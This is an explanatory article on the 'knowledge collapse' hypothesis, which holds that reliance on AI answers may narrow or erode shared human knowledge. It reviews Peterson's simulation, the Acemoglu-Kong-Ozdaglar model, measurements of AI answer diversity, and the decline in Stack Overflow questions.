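# Knowledge collapse: whether AI-generated content will hollow out shared human knowledge

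## What knowledge collapse means and how it is supposed to happen

Knowledge collapse is the hypothesis that reliance on artificial intelligence will shrink what people collectively know, even if each answer they get from it is good. The concern centres on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) introduced the term and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in January 2025. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the term for a more drastic outcome, in which a community's shared knowledge disappears altogether.

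The worry comes from ordinary cases like this one. A programmer's website crashes whenever two customers pay at the same moment. Before chatbots, she would probably have searched Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. If nobody had reported the problem, she would have posted it, and the replies would have stayed online for the next person who had it. Now she pastes the error message into a chatbot and gets a correct fix within a minute. She loses nothing, but the next programmer with the same crash finds no page about it.

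### Three processes and the links between them

A chatbot's answer may be narrower than a forum's. On Stack Overflow, three strangers might have proposed three different fixes, one of them odd, and a fourth might have warned that the popular one fails on older databases. A language model tends to return the usual fix. Peterson describes this as output toward the centre of the distribution and grants that it is generally useful. It becomes a problem when most people ask the same few systems. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) gives a reason to expect that they will: chatbots and AI summaries in web search are becoming easier to reach than alternatives such as libraries.

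The programmer also leaves no public record of her problem. She would have posted her question on the forum to get help, and once she can get help in private she has little reason to post it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, observe that the forum's existing content may be sound and that programmers still run into problems, but that "the act of reasoning in public" goes missing.

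AI-written text can also fill the record. Suppose the programmer later writes a tutorial on payment systems and has the chatbot draft half of it. Once she posts it online, other people read it and AI companies may collect it to train their next models. Even if she wrote every word herself, the chatbot might still shape the content. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of chatbots that look up documents before they answer, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then uses its list in an article written without its help.

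Each process could strengthen the others. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a loop in which language models give central answers, people who rely on those answers write texts that resemble them, developers train new models on those texts, and the new models' answers are even closer to the centre. A fall in public contributions would make this worse in two ways. First, AI-written pages would make up a larger share of new material even if their number stayed the same. Second, when a new version of the payment software introduced new bugs, nobody would write the pages from which a later model could learn the fixes, so the usual answer would also become outdated.

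The circuit can break at any of these points. Chatbots' answers might be as varied as the forum's, and people could still stop using the forum. Programmers may keep posting the hard cases that chatbots get wrong, and developers can filter the data they collect. Each process needs its own evidence, because a fall in forum questions, for instance, doesn't show whether chatbots' answers are narrow.

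### Whether the range shrinks or the whole stock

Peterson informally defines knowledge collapse as a narrowing over time of both the information available to people and their sense of what they could find out and what would be worth the effort. He includes people's attitudes because an archive is no more useful than an empty one if everyone thinks it isn't worth the time or money to visit. He calls what a community considers both possible to know and worth knowing its "epistemic horizon".

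In one of Peterson's examples, a team of all the world's biologists, with access to the internet and every other record, could compile an enormous list of species. A survey that asked everyone on Earth to name as many animals as possible in a day would produce a much shorter list, with many repetitions. Peterson cares about the shorter list, so knowledge can collapse in his sense even if no records are lost. His reason is that people act on what comes to mind. For example, a doctor who suspects that an infection came from an animal will ask the patient about the animals the doctor can think of.

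In an appendix he gives a formal definition, which treats knowledge as a distribution with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Collapse means that the variance of this distribution (a measure of its spread) approaches zero over time. This condition is far stronger than the informal one. In the limit, it leaves humanity with a single point of knowledge, whereas the informal definition already covers a community that forgets half the philosophical traditions it once knew. Later authors mostly follow the informal version. For example, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of claims in chatbots' answers and describes the risk as a shrinking range of accessible information.

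Acemoglu and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean the complete loss of a community's general knowledge. They separate general knowledge, which is useful to the whole community (how a disease works), from context-specific knowledge (this patient's symptoms). In their model, people need both and acquire them through the same effort. General knowledge decays as the world changes, so a community must keep learning to maintain it. AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to learn. If people cut their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge falls to zero and stays there, which the researchers call the "knowledge-collapse steady state". The AI's advice is then still accurate but useless, because the model assumes that context-specific knowledge has no value without the general knowledge to apply it.

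A community can meet one definition of collapse without meeting the other. General knowledge in the Acemoglu model is the precision with which a community can estimate one changing quantity, so there is no variety of ideas in it to lose. Peterson's community may still know the centre of its subject extremely well. A medical profession that treats common diseases superbly but has forgotten the rare ones would meet Peterson's informal definition, yet its general knowledge would be far from zero. A profession whose members disagree as much as ever, but all work from textbooks thirty years out of date, would have lost general knowledge without meeting Peterson's definition.

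The two definitions also imply different things about whether people will correct course. Peterson expects neglected ideas to gain value as fewer people hold them, which gives anyone who notices a reason to look for them. In the Acemoglu model, by contrast, people gain less from studying their own case when their community knows less in general, so learning falls further. This difference probably matters more than the wording of either definition in deciding how worried to be.

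Model collapse is a separate phenomenon, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases and may eventually produce material that barely resembles the original. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field still has no general definition of model collapse, and some authors expect it to cause knowledge collapse. It might, but either can happen without the other. A company can discard a degraded model while libraries and experts carry on as before. Knowledge can also collapse without any model degrading, if people stop consulting anything except a chatbot that works perfectly.

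Model collapse and knowledge collapse also have different remedies. In the research that *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reviews, keeping human-written data alongside synthetic (AI-generated) data prevents model collapse, but doing so would not bring the programmer back to the forum. Kallel and El Louadi make the same distinction, describing model collapse as a statistical property of repeated training and the human process as one that works through incentives and institutions.

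Knowledge collapse differs from misinformation because it can happen without anyone believing anything false. Peterson imagines a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer is mostly accurate, but the user doesn't learn that economists have several schools of thought on the matter. In the Acemoglu model, collapse can happen even when the advice is excellent, and past a certain level of accuracy, further improvement makes collapse more likely.

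### Older fears and older losses

Complaints that a new medium will damage knowledge go back at least to ancient Greece. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus tells the inventor of writing that it "will produce forgetfulness" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), because people who can look things up stop exercising their memory. Peterson also cites Yeh Meng-te, who argued in twelfth-century China that the rise of books had led scholars to neglect memorizing texts and comparing copies to find mistakes. He said that scholarship declined and errors were repeated as a result.

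Kallel and El Louadi object to the Acemoglu model partly because such alarms have a long history. The objection has some force, but Yeh's complaint is more specific than Plato's and closer to the present worry about AI. It concerns people who maintained a shared record as part of their own study and stopped when copies became easy to get.

Peterson cites the Roman recipe for concrete, which later builders lost, against the assumption that knowledge only ever grows. The case shows that a civilization can lose a useful technique, but it is a weak precedent for chatbots, since he mentions it alongside the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the destruction of the House of Wisdom in Baghdad. Losing knowledge through political ruin is very different from losing it through convenience. One of his footnotes has a better parallel. Christian communities at times copied canonical texts and neglected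 or banned others, and later readers assumed the missing works had little value. Modern scholars know some of the excluded authors, such as Basilides, only through their opponents' writings.

### Tools for weighing the evidence

The tails of a distribution are the rare ideas, facts or cases at its edges. They can matter a great deal. For example, Edison's team tried thousands of materials for the light bulb's filament, and Peterson points out that a practical bulb might have arrived later if no one had thought of bamboo.

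Tails can disappear by chance. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 holds an idea, and a historian writes down the views of 1,000 people picked at random. On average, the record will contain the idea once. But each person has a 0.999 chance of not holding it, so the chance that none of the 1,000 holds it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. An idea that 1 person in 100 holds would be missing from only about 1 in 23,000 such records.

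A second historian then works from the first record alone, drawing 1,000 views from it at random and allowing repeats. If the rare idea is missing from that record, it cannot come back, and if it appears once, it again faces a 37% risk of being lost. The chance that it has vanished is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Shumailov and colleagues identify this kind of sampling loss as the primary source of error in model collapse. The idea would vanish sooner if the process favoured common ideas, but it would survive if later historians consulted a single outside copy.

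An externality is an effect on others that the person causing it has no private reason to consider. If the programmer spends half an hour writing up her fix and forty later readers each save an hour, the community gains forty hours and she loses half an hour. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Acemoglu paper, explains that collective knowledge comes from hundreds of thousands of people, so each contributor gets little back from their own part. This problem existed before chatbots, but forums partly hid it because a programmer who wanted help had to ask in public. Professional norms and curiosity also keep some people contributing without a direct reward, and how many would continue is an empirical question.

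To find out whether chatbots caused a decline, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without them. The difference-in-differences method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose two forums each receive 1,000 questions a week, one about programming, where chatbots are good, and the other about a subject where they help little. A year after a chatbot's release, the programming forum receives 700 a week and the other 900. The programming forum lost 300, but it would probably have lost 100 anyway, as the other forum did, so the method attributes the remaining 200 to the chatbot.

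This reasoning holds only if the two forums would otherwise have moved in parallel. The estimate of 200 is too low if the chatbot also drew people away from the comparison forum, and too high if the programming forum was already declining faster for some other reason. Even a correct estimate covers only activity on the forum. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the reasoning they once posted on Stack Overflow into private chats and company wikis.

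Measuring AI text in the record depends on AI-text detectors, software that estimates from statistical features whether a machine wrote a text. Detectors sometimes flag human writing by mistake, and these false positives distort the measurement most when AI text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of AI text but wrongly flags 2% of human text. It would flag 90 AI articles and 198 human ones. More than two thirds of the flagged articles would be human-written, and the flagged share, 2.9%, would be nearly three times the true share of 1%. If half of the articles were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,600, 98% of them correctly.

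Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct the total, but when AI text is rare, a small error in those rates can throw the correction off. If the false-positive rate in this example had been 2.9% instead of 2%, the same number of flags could have occurred with no AI text at all. Researchers can estimate that rate by running the detector on articles written before chatbots existed. But this doesn't help with the film article that a person wrote from ChatGPT's list, which, as *RAG Collapse* points out, a detector would not flag.

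## Whether cheap AI answers narrow what people know

Peterson's argument that AI answers can narrow knowledge rests on a computer simulation in which 25 people repeatedly choose how to learn about a subject. They can learn slowly, for example by working through an archive, use something quicker, such as a two-paragraph AI summary, or not learn at all. The simulation tests whether people who choose sensibly for themselves will keep enough rare knowledge in circulation.

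### How the simulation works

The truth about the subject is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Peterson uses Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails. He calls this a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth really has such a shape. Every round has the same steps:

1. Each person weighs the price of learning against the reward they expect from it. Some people expect more than others.
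2. A person who pays full price draws one point at random from the whole curve. A person who chooses AI pays less and draws from a curve that lacks everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre.
3. Every point goes into the public record. Public knowledge is a smooth curve that the computer fits to the latest 100 points.
4. Each person earns a reward that depends on how far their own point moved the public curve towards the true one.
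5. Everyone sees the rewards and revises their estimate of what each way of learning is worth.

About 55% of a normal distribution lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, so the AI option, which is cut off there, leaves out almost half of what there is to know. A cutoff at 2 standard deviations would keep about 95%.

To measure how far public knowledge is from the truth, Peterson uses the Hellinger distance. It is 0 if two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At every point, the computer takes the square root of each curve's height and squares the difference between the two roots. It adds up these squares along the whole line, halves the total and takes the square root:

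H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

If someone's sample cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the improvement is 0.1.

People then move their estimates towards the rewards they have just seen, closing 5% of the gap by default. Someone who expected 0.10 and saw 0.20 would now expect 0.105. The formula in the April 2024 preprint reverses the subtraction, which would lower the estimate to 0.095. This is probably a misprint, because Peterson reports that fast learners protect public knowledge, and they could hardly do so if their estimates moved away from the rewards they saw.

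Every ten rounds a new generation takes over. It treats the public curve it inherits as the full range of the subject, so even samples taken without AI come from that range, and the AI option cuts off the tails of a curve that may already be too narrow. Peterson suggests that the generations could be literal or could stand for layers of AI, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited Wikipedia pages.

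Losses can compound quickly under this rule. Suppose that nobody draws on the full range of knowledge and that each generation starts with a normal curve as wide as the spread it inherited. Cutting off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean would reduce the spread to 42% of the original after one generation, 17% after two and 7% after three. The simulation is less extreme because some people still draw on the full range.

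### What cheap AI does to public knowledge

When AI costs as much as full learning, the public curve is 0.09 from the truth after nine generations. The distance rises to 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. Two normal curves with the same centre are 0.09 apart if one has a standard deviation about 17% smaller than the other's, 0.22 apart if it is 36% smaller, and 0.40 apart if it is 59% smaller.

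Peterson's preprint describes public knowledge in the two discounted cases as "2.3 or 3.2 times further away from the truth". The 2.3, which the abstract of the journal version repeats, is consistent with the preprint's distances, allowing for rounding. The 3.2 is not, because the distances of 0.40 and 0.09 give a ratio of about 4.4.

Knowledge narrows here even though everyone makes reasonable choices, because of an externality. The person who buys an AI sample keeps the discount, while the sample adds another point to the crowded middle of the public record and pushes out an older, possibly rare one. The public curve gives every point equal weight because, Peterson argues, the public can't evaluate every claim in circulation.

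The effect nearly disappears if AI cuts off only the ideas beyond 2 standard deviations from the mean. It also weakens when people learn quickly, because they notice sooner that rare ideas have become more rewarding and go back to looking for them without AI. Peterson finds that fast learning can offset a larger discount on AI answers, and that a small discount does little harm even if people learn slowly.

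The generational rule matters most for whether knowledge collapses or only thins. When Peterson removes it, the public loses some of the tails, but then the loss stops growing. With the rule, the loss is much greater, and it makes little difference whether a generation lasts 3 rounds or 20. So the progressive collapse depends on assuming that newcomers can't reach beyond what their predecessors knew, although real newcomers can do so because libraries keep old books. Peterson defends the rule by arguing that people may take an idea's neglect as a sign that it had little value. That seems plausible for an obscure philosopher but less so for a rare disease, since patients will keep turning up with it.

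The simulation also assumes, without measuring it, that AI answers lack rare ideas. This truncation is a strong assumption because it gives a rare idea no chance of appearing, however many people ask. A chatbot that mentioned the idea in one of every 1,000 answers would still pass it on to about 1,000 of every million people who asked.

### How narrow AI answers are

Wright and colleagues ran the largest test so far, in a study led from the University of Copenhagen. They asked 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Each topic had 200 different requests, such as asking for an essay. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and other software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

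They scored each set of claims by its Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use to count species. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different claims, the score is:

D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The resulting score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four claims that appear equally often score 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2. The researchers also adjusted for the fact that a sample from a varied source misses more rare claims than a sample of the same size from a uniform one.

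To compare search with AI answers, Wright and colleagues collected up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic. The pages scored 3,110 for diversity on average and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The researchers treat this gap as a minimum because their sample of search results was less complete than their samples of AI answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16%, because the baseline is then Google's higher score.

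Most models scored far lower than GPT-5. The average score was about 940 for models that answered from memory and about 1,600 for models that could use web pages. Typical AI answers had about 30% of the variety of the search results when models answered from memory, and about half when they could use web pages.

Newer models, however, gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. The truncation Peterson describes therefore seems to be getting milder. But larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text and repeat the same passages. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap with search may have changed since.

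Access to web pages helped some countries' topics more than others. Topics about the United States gained a lot, possibly because the researchers ran their searches from there. For five of the eight countries Wright and colleagues examined, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the Wikipedia in the local language, and the local-language Wikipedia was not clearly the better match for any country. The requests were in English, so this doesn't show what someone asking in Portuguese or Hindi would get.

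The comparison probably makes search look better than it is, because few people read 40 pages about a topic, and people who enter the same query mostly see the same top results. The measure also counts false and irrelevant claims as diversity, and Wright and colleagues accept that diversity needs to be judged alongside accuracy and relevance. But they searched only for the name of each topic, and real users would type many different queries and find more pages.

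A single score can't show which ideas go missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* compares how eight families of models answer questions about climate change before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The researchers asked each model for the best way to tackle the climate crisis, using 64 wordings 50 times each. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in large models without post-training. An increase of that size would raise a 20% chance of a mention to 92%.

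After post-training, models mentioned social and political approaches, alternative economic systems, and nuclear energy less often. Fast, low-cost models from the leading companies mentioned nuclear energy much more often, but mentioned social and economic change even less. On poverty and homelessness, post-training made models more likely to suggest universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms to how landlords operate.

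Some of this narrowing may come from the prompts, which asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, often in a sentence. A model that answers "renewable energy" may still be able to produce the alternatives. The untreated models are also an odd standard of comparison, because hardly anyone uses them. Still, many people do ask chatbots for the best solution to a problem, and if most of them get the same answer, the alternatives will receive less attention.

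### Whether users can simply ask for more

One reply is that anyone who wants other views can ask for them. Peterson tested this in early 2024 with four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. He asked them what philosophers say human well-being depends on, then tried four other wordings meant to produce more varied answers. He matched the names in the answers against a list of 2,693 philosophers and schools of thought.

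Peterson's plain question to GPT-3.5 produced the equivalent of about 77 equally common names, when his figures are converted to the scale that Wright and colleagues use. Asking for "diverse philosophers" reduced this to about 19. Asking for philosophers from each of 34 regions in turn, such as China or the Islamic world, raised it to almost 800. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, the only other models for which he reports this comparison, also gave their most varied answers to the regional prompt.

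A user could get the rare names out of the models, which counts against a literal reading of truncation. But Peterson supplied the regions in his prompts, and someone who has never heard of Islamic philosophy is unlikely to ask for it. Across all the prompts, Aristotle still received 4,779 mentions and Avicenna, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, only 83.

General instructions to think more broadly have had mixed success. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, telling models to brainstorm before answering brought back some neglected climate solutions, but the models still almost never mentioned alternative economic systems. A model trained specifically on climate questions kept more of the original range of solutions.

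### Whether narrower answers lead to narrower beliefs

Chatbot users may hold varied beliefs even if the chatbots' answers are narrow, because people also learn from colleagues, books and their own experience. Some people who ask a chatbot about inflation would otherwise have learned nothing about it. In Peterson's simulation, such a person can still do harm, because their ordinary idea displaces a rare one from the latest 100. In reality, an economist with unusual views doesn't forget them when someone else learns the standard account. The simulation is therefore more convincing as a model of public attention than of everything experts know.

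In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in people by analysing about 740,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset that covers a year of activity on a site offering free access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how far apart they were. They were mainly interested in morality, politics and religion.

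Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The evidence of a decline was stronger around the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Each time, the trend in diversity turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves, all six measures pointed to a decline after a switch, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

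Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Messages are also an imperfect measure of beliefs. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for coding and discusses religion with friends instead would look narrower in the data, even if her beliefs hadn't changed.

They also propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on AI being cheap. In their mathematical model, an AI system learns from its users' opinions and passes the combined result back to them. Each user treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own earlier opinion, and so counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from the more confident opinion, and the cycle repeats. Let n be the number of users, a the weight that the AI gives each user's view, and b the weight that each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group is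 certain to miss the truth if:

n × a × b > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the users in the model never talk to one another, and the AI has no source of information besides them. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could counteract the effect.

They cite laboratory experiments in which people's opinions became less diverse after using AI, but consider those settings too artificial to show what happens in ordinary use. They suggest a better test, which would use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for a random selection of people. Researchers could give some users broader answers for several months, then ask everyone to list the possible explanations for something like inflation. If both groups' lists were equally long and varied, the narrowness of ordinary chatbot answers would matter much less.

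### Peterson's remedies

Peterson doesn't think his results justify a ban on AI. His proposals correspond to the simulation's settings, but he doesn't test them there.

Public funding for scholarship and the arts would reduce AI's price advantage by making slower ways of learning cheaper. He also wants attention to the income of journalists who produce new information, since AI could take away the revenue that funds their work.

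He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, somebody should read the whole book and report what the summary distorted. The report adds what a full reading found to the public record, and the other hundred learn faster because it shows them what they missed.

To prevent the generational reset, Peterson recommends avoiding chains in which one AI system summarizes another's output. He also wants people to be able to tell human writing from AI writing and to reach original texts directly. A new generation could then draw on the full range of sources, including ideas its predecessors neglected.

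The remaining proposals would reduce truncation. Developers could have a system generate several answers and reorder them so that less common views appear. They could also watch for bias in the human ratings they train on, since people may prefer one simple answer to a survey of the options. Teachers could ask students what an AI answer leaves out as well as whether it is true. Reducing truncation is probably the most promising approach, because developers control it directly and Wright and colleagues have already measured progress. In the simulation, even a large discount would do little damage if AI answers covered all but the rarest ideas.

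## Whether people stop adding to shared knowledge

People could add less to shared knowledge even if chatbots gave answers as varied as a library's. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of this risk, the effort people put into their own problems also adds to general knowledge, and accurate AI advice replaces part of that effort.

### How the stock of knowledge rises and falls

General knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's estimate, or 1 divided by its variance. From one period to the next, X changes like this:

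1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + contribution) + drift

The contribution is what everyone's effort adds during the period, and the drift is how much the world changes before the next one.

Suppose the drift is 0.1 and X is 5. A contribution of 5 raises X to 10 and the drift brings it back to 5, so knowledge stays level. If the contribution drops to 2 and stays there, X settles near 3.6. If people contribute nothing, X falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2, and keeps falling towards zero.

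A small but steady contribution would therefore preserve some knowledge. Knowledge can vanish only if effort falls along with it, which happens in the model because the reward for effort also shrinks. How sharply effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in effort when the reward changes by 1%. Collapse becomes a self-reinforcing trap if the elasticity is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third, which is a very strong response.

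The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain knowledge. When knowledge is already scarce, a community with a tenth as much of it needs only about a hundredth of the effort to maintain it, while the reward for effort drops to about a third. With an elasticity of 3, people's effort falls to about a thirtieth, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to about a three-hundredth, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks further.

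Above 4, the community has a tipping point. Knowledge that starts below it falls to zero, and knowledge that starts above it settles at a high level. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large long-run loss. Below 4 there is no tipping point, but more accurate advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles, and that level approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection.

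### Less precise advice or better pooling

Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare in the model rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Improving advice that is already good helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm than the last.

One remedy is therefore to make the advice less precise. A regulator would add random error to AI recommendations to keep their accuracy at the best level. If shared knowledge had already fallen too low, the regulator would first withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge.

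The regulator would have little room for error, because in the model the best accuracy for very large communities is a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, and that fraction is above 80% whenever the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that anyone would adopt the policy, since no company wants to make its product worse and no country that leads in AI wants AI limited. They think restrictions are more realistic in professions that already regulate advice.

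The other remedy is to get better at pooling what people learn, so that each person's effort helps more of the others. In the model, this always raises welfare and lowers the tipping point. But the returns diminish quickly, because the AI accuracy that a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. Going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double it. AI could also improve the pooling, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

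### Weak points in the model

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations, because licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning even if AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues say that compulsory training would also make effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and counting what they share publicly. They concede that this would measure how contributions respond to AI, which isn't quite the elasticity in the model.

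The model also depends on personal advice being worthless without general knowledge. That is plausible for a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but not how the disease works, though less so for a programmer, who can paste in a working fix without understanding databases. If knowledge of one's own case had even a small value on its own, people would still make some effort in a community with no general knowledge. That effort would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero, so complete collapse could not last.

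The basic version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They add that AI may help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation.

Mathematics now provides stronger counterexamples. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). AI settled several other long-open problems that autumn. These results are new general knowledge, and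 they didn't come from people solving their own problems.

Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated this kind of case. An extension of their model adds synthetic data, which here means knowledge that AI generates without human effort:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + contribution + synthetic data) + drift

With a drift of 0.1 and synthetic data worth 0.5 per period, X would settle at 2 even if people contributed nothing. Synthetic data therefore keeps knowledge from falling to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to produce real novelty where a computer can check the result, such as in formal proofs. They expect AI output to become self-referential where checking is slow or costly.

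This is a good reply for medicine or finance, where no program can confirm that a treatment or an investment will work, but it is weaker as a claim about AI progress in general. The extension holds synthetic data constant while the advice improves, but the same advances might raise both, and we can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

### The fall in Stack Overflow questions

Stack Overflow offers the clearest evidence that people have stopped contributing somewhere. Users asked 207,204 questions there in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives later figures from the site's public database, with 1,019 questions in August 2026 and 969 in September. It lists only 1,175 for July, so the figure for any single month is uncertain. The database also leaves out deleted questions,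 and moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the real decline is probably steeper.

The decline began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. PPC Land's annual totals fell about 8% a year, from 2.18 million questions in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and then about 57% a year, to 109,000 in 2025. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* warns against attributing all of the later fall to AI, because the site also had a moderators' strike in 2023 and changed its rules on AI content. Many users had long complained that moderators were hostile to beginners.

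In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs used the difference-in-differences method to isolate ChatGPT's effect. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

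Over the first six months, posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell by 15% on average relative to the comparison sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, though the statistical evidence for that decline is weaker. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a minimum, since ChatGPT probably took some activity from the comparison sites too.

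Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received, so the posts lost to ChatGPT don't seem to have been mainly bad ones. Users at every level of experience posted less. The drop was about 8% for first-time posters, more than 20% for users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% for those with more than 100. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. The researchers suggest that answering became less rewarding as the audience shrank, which would be a small version of the feedback in the Acemoglu model.

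Experts may have left faster since then. In a University of Auckland study, Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate (reported in The News International, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, 2026).

### Which questions disappeared

The loss would matter less if the only questions people had stopped asking were ones the archive already answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release and about 7% three years later. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Rarer topics also gained share, and the researchers found no such shift between 2019 and 2022.

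The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen even though their share rose, because people now ask far fewer questions overall. KIberblick counts 109,120 questions on the whole site in November 2022 and 4,166 in December 2025. If Han and colleagues' shares applied to every subject, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,400 a month to 2,200, and basic ones from about 36,500 to 280. These numbers are only a rough illustration because the shares come from Python questions alone, but a smaller estimate of the overall decline leads to the same conclusion. Han and colleagues estimate that by late 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below their earlier trend. With that decline, advanced questions would still have fallen from 15 to about 11 for every 100 questions that people would otherwise have asked.

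New problems kept reaching the site, at least at first. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*. People who had mainly answered questions asked as many questions as before, more of them about new or fast-growing topics, but posted fewer answers. People who had mainly asked questions began to answer more. Their answers were worded more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The study has no comparison site, so other changes in those two years could have contributed.

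Stack Overflow is more optimistic. In a reply to critics, reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company reports that 64% of the developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions. It says developers also ask more advanced questions and use the site to verify AI answers. That may be true of the people who remain, but they appear to be few, judging by the counts. The company has also opened a site where AI agents exchange solutions. If it works, it would be one form of the better pooling that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend.

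### Why Reddit did not follow

Reddit, a site of user-run communities, shows no comparable fall. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities, where members mostly share projects and photos. To avoid seasonal effects, it compared December 2022 through May 2023 with the same months a year earlier.

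Posts in the informational communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with anything from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated beforehand that they could reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more, so their result is better evidence against a large fall like Stack Overflow's than against a small one.

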